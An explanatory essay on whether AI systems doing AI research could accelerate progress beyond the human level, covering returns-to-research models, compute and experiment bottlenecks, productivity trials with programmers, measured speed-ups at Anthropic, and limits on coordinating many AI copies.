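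Now suppose AI does the research. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Each improvement therefore raises the growth rate by adding researchers and lowers it by using up an idea. The ratio r = λ/β determines which effect is stronger. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates when r is above 1, stays exponential when r is 1, and slows when r is below 1.

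If λ is 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the doubling before it. With the first doubling as the unit of time, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times the efficiency) | Time for 20 doublings (about 1,000,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53.5 | about 1,100 |

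If the first doubling took three months, a thousandfold improvement would take about 19 months at an r of 1.2, two and a half years at 1, and 13 years at 0.7.

In the last row, progress slows a great deal but never stops. At an r of 0.7, efficiency eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power 2.3, so ten times as many years yield roughly 200 times the efficiency. The model puts no hard cap on A for any value of β, however quickly ideas get harder to find.

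A low enough r could look like a cap in practice, though. At r = 0.45, if the first doubling took three months, a 32-fold improvement would take about 13 years and a roughly thousandfold one about 900 years. This soft cap would start to slow progress soon after AI took over the research. If AI takes over at roughly the human level, there would be a real connection between the soft cap and that level.

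But the calculation assumes that the number of chips stays fixed. If computing power C grows too, then R is proportional to C × A. When r is below 1, software efficiency eventually doubles r/(1 − r) times for every doubling of computing power. At an r of 0.7 that is 2.3 doublings, and at 0.45 it is still 0.8. So even weak returns to research allow exponential progress in software as long as computing power grows exponentially.

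When r is above 1, the model fails in the other direction, by predicting infinite efficiency in a finite time. At an r of 1.2, efficiency would double infinitely many times within 9.2 units of time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He shows that larger improvements can't produce infinite growth by themselves, because the time each round of improvement takes would also have to shrink towards zero.

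Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then use the faster computers to double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that the speed reaches infinity after four years. If no round could take less than a month, the speed would eventually double every month instead. Such a minimum limits how fast AI improves but not how good it can become.

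### What a cap would need

To produce a hard cap, we have to add an upper bound on A to the equation or make returns fall to zero. Ord warns that this is easy to do, and that the standard model has no cap only because of its simple form. One way is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − A/K), where K is the highest efficiency that software can reach. This factor lowers the growth rate by only 1% when A is 1% of K, but by 90% when A is 90% of K, and A never exceeds K.

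The ceiling hardly shows in early data, as with the S-curves fitted to METR's time horizons, so steady past progress is weak evidence that there is no ceiling. But a higher r brings AI to the ceiling, K, sooner without changing where the ceiling is. Anyone who expects AI-assisted research to stop near the human level therefore needs evidence that the ceiling is there, not just that research is getting harder.

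### Moore's law and eighteen times the effort

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues published the best-known measurements of how ideas get harder to find. One of their examples is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it needed about eighteen times as much research effort to do so. Thorstad cites this as evidence that an intelligence explosion would not last.

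In terms of r, the same figures are much less discouraging. When A and R both grow at steady rates, the added effort must exactly offset the added difficulty. This happens when

r = (number of times A doubled) / (number of times R doubled)

Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little more than four doublings. So r, the number of doublings in transistor count per doubling of research effort, was about 5. If AI had done all this research on the chips it was improving, and nothing else had slowed it, each doubling in transistor count would have taken a little over half as long as the one before.

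Moore's law also illustrates the other kind of limit, an upper bound on A. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and according to Thorstad, most forecasters think the law will end this decade or has ended already. A technology can reach such a bound even when returns to research are high.

An eighteenfold increase in research effort is also less of an obstacle for AI than it was for the chip industry, which took 43 years to achieve it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and at that rate a developer could run eighteen times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. This comparison is slightly circular, because part of the tenfold growth comes from better algorithms, and those are the ideas that may be getting harder to find. Better hardware and more investment alone multiply computing power by 3.75 a year, and at that rate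 the eighteenfold increase takes a little over two years.

The contrast with human research as a whole is even larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that global research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, and that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. AI's growth has had a limited effect on total research effort because AI has done only a small part of the thinking, but the effect would be very large once AI did as much as people.

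However, eighteen copies of one AI model may not contribute as much as eighteen different researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI research has a history of herding around popular ideas, and cite a study of 241 academic subjects which found that it is harder for new ideas to become established in fields that publish more papers. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research might one day get stuck in this way, as any field might. In the model, herding corresponds to a low value of λ. If λ is 0.5, eighteen times as many researchers make progress only 4.2 times as fast. That lowers r and could turn an acceleration into a slowdown, but it couldn't stop progress.

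### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r for AI software in much the same way, by comparing how fast the software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures effort by the number of human researchers in a field. It finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1. If so, Forethought argues, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could lead to far more advanced ones within months, without additional computing power.

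Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a new estimate of r. His main evidence is the fall in the computation that models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. He combines this with three estimates of how much more efficient training has become and gets an overall improvement of about 2.5 times a year. Staff at the leading AI companies, his measure of research effort, grew about 2.4 times a year. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.33 times a year and effort 1.24 times, so r, the ratio of the two, is about 1.07.

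Tadepalli also collects five earlier estimates. Two are from Forethought, one by Eth and Davidson and one by Davidson and Houlden. The other three are by researchers at Epoch AI, one by Erdil and colleagues and two by Ho and Whitfill. The last column applies the model to each central estimate, with λ equal to 1 and the length of the first doubling as the unit of time.

| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of r | Range | Time for 10 doublings |
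|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several types | none given | 1 to 4 | 2.5 to 10 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 5.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 3.5 |
| Tadepalli | language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 8.2 |

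Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1, so we can't say with any confidence whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down. The largest uncertainty is how fast software is improving, which Tadepalli puts anywhere from about 1.5 to 7.5 times a year. He calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in his model would.

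The estimates share two weaknesses. First, they mostly measure effort by counting people, and r is lower if the growing amount of computing power that companies use for experiments also counts as effort. Second, they assume that r will stay the same. Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example applies here too, since a value of r from the past decade is evidence about that decade and may not hold later. Some of that decade's gains can't be repeated. Tadepalli gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

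The lowest central estimate comes from computer chess, where the returns to research (r) were probably below 1. Chess programs still progressed far beyond the best human players. However, people did most of that research while computing power kept growing, so it is not a test of fully automated research.

Progress in other sectors could also speed up software research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that improve one another, such as better software that helps to design better chips. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if all the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if the software loop alone is not. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere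 leads to infinite growth within six years. Any model that predicts infinite growth must stop being accurate by the time it gets there, but the simulation still shows that a little automation in other sectors can matter a lot.

### More efficient is not the same as more able

A more basic problem with using r to predict how capable AI will become is that the model describes software that does the same work with less computation. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and notes that it isn't really a model of growing intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent when that was a better use of their time.

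Tadepalli raises a related objection. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is just as doubtful that enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace an excellent one.

His own model therefore has two requirements for an explosion. Efficiency has to improve fast enough, which is the usual condition that r is above 1. The share of research tasks that AI can do at all also has to grow fast enough, because otherwise the remaining human tasks hold everything up. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited computing power, total research output can't exceed what the human researchers would produce alone multiplied by

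(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, AI that can do half of the tasks could raise research output at most sixfold, and AI that can do 90% of them could raise it at most about 370-fold.

Here a limit on AI's abilities would eventually stop research from accelerating. If AI could never learn some kinds of research judgment that make up half of the work, AI progress would speed up by up to six times and then slow again as ideas got harder to find. Progress would continue, because human researchers would still be working, with better tools than before.

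Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share is growing. He assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI, and combines the horizons with data on how long such tasks take people. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Counting only the part of this growth that comes from better software, he estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, against a threshold of 1.

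In a simulation that varies every input within its plausible range, both requirements hold in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases.

The capability figure is less certain than the simulation suggests, because much of AI research is messier than METR's tasks. For example, there is no answer key for choosing which question is worth a month of work, and a long time horizon on programming tasks is weak evidence that an AI would choose well.

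Ord makes a similar point about efficiency. Even with unlimited effective compute, a system trained by current methods might not do well on tasks where nothing can reliably score its answers. Efficiency could therefore improve enormously while AI remained no better than people at some open-ended work. The feedback loop would then make AI cheaper and faster at everything it could already do, and better at tasks with easily checked results, but it would not necessarily make AI better than the best humans at every task.

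### How much room software has left

Nobody has a reliable figure for K, the highest efficiency that software can reach. Ord lists several limits that might end an explosion. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible AI on the same hardware. Training data may lack information about some subjects, particularly knowledge that people never put into words. The first systems to take over the research may have flaws that stop progress early. Ord gives no number for any of these limits, and only the one on training data is obviously connected to human abilities.

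Algorithmic efficiency has so far improved with no sign of nearing a limit, though the early part of an S-curve would look the same. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match a leading image classifier from 2012 has fallen about threefold a year. Ten years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of about 59,000. Some newer estimates for modern models are about sixfold a year. Most of the gains came from many small changes, with only a few large breakthroughs, so progress has not depended on any single idea.

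The human brain shows that at least its own efficiency is possible. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the middle of Carlsmith's estimates, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years. Meta used about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, forty times as many, to train its largest Llama 3 model, which was still worse than an educated thirty-year-old at many things. On these figures, training could become at least forty times more efficient. That factor is very uncertain, though. If the brain performs only 10¹³ operations a second, the factor is about 4,000, and if it performs 10¹⁷, the model used less computation than the brain.

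This comparison gives a minimum for K. Evolution had to produce a brain that fits in a skull, runs on food and grows from a single cell, and there is no reason to think the result is the most efficient way to learn.

Even if no learning system can be more efficient than the brain, and AI research only brings software up to that limit, AI would not have to stop at the human level. The largest data centre of 2026 has the computing power of about a million brains, by Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power. A developer could use that capacity to give a system far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, or to let it work on one problem for the equivalent of centuries. Its ability would stop at the human level only if the extra computation and experience added nothing.

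## What slows AI-assisted research

The model of the feedback loop includes researchers but leaves out the experiments they need to run, which take computing power. Suppose a team spends 14 days planning a new training method and 14 days testing it on the company's chips. If AI lets the team think ten times faster, the project takes 15.4 days instead of 28, so the team works 1.8 times as fast. If thinking took no time, the test would still take 14 days, and the team would be only twice as fast. The bottleneck argument is that while the supply of experiments stays fixed, each further gain in thinking speed helps less than the one before.

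The example assumes that the team runs the same test no matter how long it thinks. With more time to think, it might design a shorter test or work out that it doesn't need one. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

### How far thought can replace experiments

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing power to labour by σ%. (The σ in Tadepalli's model of automation describes something else, how well progress on one research task makes up for a lack of progress on another. Tadepalli leaves shortages of computing power for experiments out of that model.)

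If labour and computing power matter equally, the speed of research is

F = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour, whether people or AI systems do it. Both are multiples of their starting levels, so F starts at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = √(K × L). When σ is below 1 and K stays at 1, F can't exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), however large L becomes.

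| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

The first row describes the team that plans and then tests. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.83 raises the limit from 2 to 32, so a small error in σ changes the forecast a lot. The rows differ much less at ten times the labour, so we can't learn much about the limit from the modest speed-ups of the first years of automation.

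The limit applies to the speed of research, not to how good AI can get. Research at twice the old speed still makes progress, although it would gradually slow down as ideas got harder to find. In this formula, doubling the computing power for experiments also doubles the limit, and the supply of chips is still growing quickly.

### Estimates from four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, the two are good substitutes. From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that a shortage of computing power hardly slows AI research.

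They then tried a second version, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, which keep growing. In this version, they counted the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

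The two versions differ because they combine the same spending figures with opposite price trends. Suppose a unit of computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest model comes to need 1,000 times as many units. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much. In the first version, companies shifted their spending towards computing power as it got cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. In the second, they shifted their spending towards full-size experiments even though the price of these was rising faster than wages, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

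The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also fragile, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is below 1, their own dividing line. The constraint would still be weak at that value, because with equal weights it would limit the speed-up to about 300 times.

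Below the dividing line in Whitfill and Wu's model, software progress on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an intelligence explosion.

### Better experiments and smaller ones

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. If one in 20 ideas works, a researcher who learns to pick ideas that work one time in five will get four times as many successes from the same chips. AI may be able to do this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But in this example, even a researcher who never picked a bad idea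 would get only 20 times as many successes from the same chips.

Researchers can also learn from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reveals as much as a full-size one, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. Human researchers already work this way, and Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change their conclusion. The conclusion would change if AI kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

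But some discoveries may not show up in small tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as models get larger. A researcher who tried such a change on a tiny model might see no benefit and drop it. Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. That could ease the bottleneck somewhat, because AI systems can write, check and sort data. However, someone still has to train a model to learn whether the data helped.

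Running AI researchers also takes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the chips for running AI researchers, for experiments and for training the final model as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and data. If a company with a fixed number of chips doubles its AI workforce, it has fewer chips left to test that workforce's ideas.

### Waiting for factories, patients and voters

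More computing power can't shorten every delay. A new chip factory usually takes years to build, and each wafer of advanced chips then takes about three months to process. An AI system might design a much better chip in a day, but its developers would still wait years to use that chip in large numbers.

Waits are longer in medicine. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so a system that could design vaccines instantly would have saved only two days. The US regulator authorised the vaccine eleven months later, which was extraordinarily fast.

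A delay can postpone progress without lowering its rate. Suppose every drug needs eight years of trials, and AI helps researchers start trials on ten times as many drugs this year. If there are enough patients and doctors, ten times as many drugs can finish trials eight years from now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that, in research generally, a fixed lag of a few years would postpone a burst of progress but not cancel it. But when each experiment depends on the result of the last, the delays add up. Ten such experiments of a year each take at least ten years, however fast anyone thinks in between.

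The same work estimates how much thinking contributes to research across all fields. Wages make up about 70% of US research spending, so it gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and everything else, such as laboratories and equipment, 0.3. It assumes a σ of 1, in which case a thousand times as much thinking in the same laboratories would raise research effort 126-fold. If σ were 0.5 with the same weights, no amount of thinking could raise it more than 3.3-fold. The forecast for laboratory science therefore also depends mostly on σ, which nobody has measured well.

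Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the need to learn from the real world limits how fast AI can improve. Self-driving cars took many years to improve because mistakes on the road are dangerous, so companies could expand their fleets only gradually. To go beyond existing human knowledge in areas like medicine or economic policy, AI may need experiments on people, and they think societies will not and should not allow those experiments to multiply quickly.

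The AI Futures Project replies that this underrates how much data efficiency could improve. Current systems need an enormous amount of experience, but future ones may not. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving cars have covered many millions of miles. A system that learned as efficiently as the teenager, and shared what it learned with every copy, would need far less time on the road.

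Learning more efficiently helps less in medicine than in driving. A more efficient learner could draw the right conclusion from 200 patients instead of 2,000, but if a side effect takes five years to appear, every learner has to wait five years. This delay isn't a reason to expect AI to stop at the human level, though, because human scientists wait just as long, and an AI system could use the same trials to choose better drugs than any person would. The delay also has little effect on the software side of AI research, which depends far more on chips than on clinical trials.

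### Trials with programmers

Programming is a large part of AI research, and randomised trials have tested whether AI speeds it up. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of METR's first trial. In early 2025, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools, and those tasks took 19% longer.

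This result had a wide range of uncertainty, from 2% to 39%, and newer evidence suggests a speedup instead. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time needed by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the newcomers, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. More programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

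A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated an uneven speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the programmer whom AI helped most. These speed-ups are small compared with what AI companies report, but the tools tested are now more than a year old. METR was redesigning the study in February 2026, so there is no equally careful measurement for the models of late 2026.

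### Writing most of the code

The companies' own figures are much larger, but many of them measure something other than speed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Google and about 80% at Anthropic and OpenAI. These percentages don't imply that the companies work four or five times as fast.

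Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and 60% on everything else. If AI does 80% of the coding without taking any of the researcher's time, the same work takes 68% of a week, so the researcher is about 1.5 times as fast. If checking the AI's code takes half as long as writing it would have, the work takes 84% of a week and the speed-up is only 1.2. Even if AI wrote all the code perfectly, the researcher would be less than 1.7 times as fast, unless AI also helped with the other 60%.

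Counting lines of code has a similar problem. METR (2026) examined how the value of Anthropic's research would change if each researcher produced eight times as much code. Some of that code may contribute nothing, such as code people produce because they enjoy it. Anthropic suggested in the spring that its model Claude Mythos Preview had made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of this claim, in which AI helps the company as much as if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

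A better measure is how much of the whole job AI does. Bodkin and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

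Human approval could become the bottleneck, as Anthropic has predicted. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of strain in public AI projects, where the amount of code has grown and reviewers make fewer comments per line. Companies can remove this bottleneck by checking less, and one OpenAI researcher quoted in their paper says he barely looks at raw code any more. Checking less would speed up research in the short run, but unnoticed mistakes can spoil an expensive training run.

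Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, several of which would help identify bottlenecks. These include how researchers divide their time, how companies divide their computing power between activities, and how much of the research budget goes to computing power instead of staff. If researchers spent most of their day waiting for results, for example, faster coding would no longer help much. Another measure tracks progress itself, by how much less computation a model needs each year to reach a fixed score. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing tests mostly cover software engineering and provide little evidence of whether AI can come up with good ideas or choose between them.

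### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an example of AI improving the systems that produce it. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve builds on the best ones. Genewein and colleagues credit it with finding faster ways to multiply matrices and improving circuits in production chips. According to Whitfill and Wu, it also reduced the time needed to train a large language model by 1%.

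Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one piece of the training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. That piece must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved only about 5%.

If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a 1% saving is worth a little over three days of ordinary progress. It would take 69 such savings to halve the cost of training. Savings could add up this way, since past efficiency gains have also come mostly from many small changes. But AlphaEvolve needs a fast automatic test. It can time a piece of code in seconds, whereas scoring a new way of training large models requires training one.

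### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most direct evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

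Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Anthropic was slightly more cautious, telling the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher.

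Faster progress doesn't have to come from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models began improving nearly twice as fast in April 2024, when AI did very little AI research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the explanation. Outsiders can't check this because of the redactions in METR's report.

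If AI did double the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training computation. If each normally provides half and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that σ is 1, so labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

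Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about 12 times, but self-reports are weak evidence of the actual speed-up. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Cotra's calculation also holds computing power for experiments at its old rate of growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers suddenly get faster has a strong reason to give them more chips. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

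labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour with the same chips, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the speed-up. His objection is compatible with METR's finding about training, because chips for experiments are a separate part of the budget.

### A faster pace with an unknown limit

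These measurements are hard to reconcile with the prediction that progress will stop as AI approaches the human level. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. Some experts had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. But the evidence comes mainly from one company and from tasks with clear answers, so it is weaker for open-ended work.

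It also can't rule out a strong bottleneck later. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, software progress on fixed research compute could never more than double in speed. Cotra's range of a two- to threefold speed-up is at or above that limit, so it would be good evidence for a higher σ if research compute had kept growing at its old rate. But if Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips, as Tadepalli argues, the same speed-up is possible even with a low σ.

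*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some experts expected automated research to accelerate rapidly, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing tools. To test which view is closer to the truth, a company could hold its research compute fixed for several months while its AI researchers improved. If software progress kept getting faster, better reasoning would be substituting for experiments. If its pace levelled off, further progress would depend mainly on the supply of chips. That supply would loosely limit the speed of research, but the work would still go faster than it did without AI, and the resulting systems could still improve past the best humans.

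## Many human-level systems working together

Even if no single AI system ever does better than a capable person, AI as a whole might, because people have the same limit and get past it by working together in companies, universities and governments. Genewein and colleagues argue that human-level AI systems could form groups more capable than any human organisation, even if no member were a genius. They consider this plausible but not certain, and think the main question is how many kinds of work it would apply to.

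### Copying and pooling experience

The argument starts from the fact that a developer can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, whereas a company that wants another engineer like its best one has to train somebody for years and gets a different person. The developer can also start 500 copies on Monday, stop them on Friday, and run them all faster when better chips arrive.

Copies can also pool what they learn. If 1,000 copies each spend a month on different legal cases and then combine their experience, every copy can draw on about 83 years of practice. Copies of the same model can also share the changes that training makes to their neural networks. But Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn to decide well, and that current systems are poor at learning continually.

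Large human organisations need layers of managers partly because nobody can talk to 50,000 employees. An AI chief executive could almost literally talk to all of them, so a very large group might need far fewer layers.

### How many copies a budget buys

Part of the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute comes from rising investment. A company with a fixed budget gains only from the drop in the cost of running a given task, which is at least fourfold a year.

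Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the number of AI systems the world can run grows about 25-fold a year. This combines a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability with 2.5 times as much hardware each year. If a company can afford 1,000 human-level copies today, the three growth rates give:

| Yearly growth | What it includes | Copies after three years |
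|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | fixed budget, cautious estimate | 64,000 |
| 10-fold | fixed budget, recent fall in prices | 1,000,000 |
| 25-fold | falling prices and a growing stock of hardware | 15,625,000 |

The tenfold figure comes from prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a model that scored higher on a test of general knowledge cost about $0.04. Competition between sellers accounts for some of that fall, so the fourfold figure is safer. The starting number matters just as much. If the company could afford to run only one copy of the first human-level system, fourfold annual growth would give it 64 copies after three years, no more than the staff of a small firm.

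Still, 64,000 copies working around the clock at a human pace would put in as many hours in one year as 28,000 people do in ten. In hours alone, that is roughly the threshold Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. Whether the copies would achieve as much depends on how well they can divide the work.

### Work that has to be done in order

Some steps can't begin until others have finished. If a share s of a job has to be done in order and n workers divide the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

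1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If that part is 5% of the job, ten workers finish 6.9 times faster than one, 100 workers 16.8 times faster, and a million workers just under 20 times faster, which is the limit however many are added.

The law limits how quickly a group can finish one job, but the group can do many jobs at once. A developer can also use faster hardware to shorten the part of a job that can't be divided. An employer can't speed up a person this way.

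Dividing work among agents also creates extra work. *SquidAgent* (2026) gives a rule for when it still saves time. A group takes as long as its slowest member, plus the time members spend finding out the same things separately and making their results fit together. Suppose a job has four parts that take 10, 10, 10 and 30 minutes. One agent would need 60 minutes. Four agents would need 30, but if duplicated work and fitting the results together add 35 minutes, they take 65 and the single agent finishes first.

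This overhead tends to rise as the group grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to talk, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that the total number of turns the agents took grew faster than the group did. By their formula, going from three agents to six multiplies the number of turns by about 2.9. They conclude that when total computation is fixed, having more than three or four agents leaves each one too little for its own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software development, where the first few extra agents lowered the number of tokens used per agent and later ones raised it.

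Both results come from small groups whose members communicate in ordinary text. Kim and colleagues note that the coordination overhead could change if models exchanged their internal representations directly. Large companies also avoid most of the 499,500 conversations by organising people into departments, and AI groups could do the same.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

A vote removes mistakes only if the voters make different ones, and copies of one model have all learned from the same data. Suppose n copies each estimate a quantity and we average their answers. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, the average is only as accurate as that of

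n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent estimators and a million copies are worth five.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if every agent receives the same evidence, no conversation between them can contain more information about the answer than that evidence does. Talking can still help agents reason better about the evidence, but it can also mislead them. Suppose that in each round, an agent with the wrong answer has a 20% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 67%, so talking helps a group that starts at 50% and hurts one that starts at 80%.

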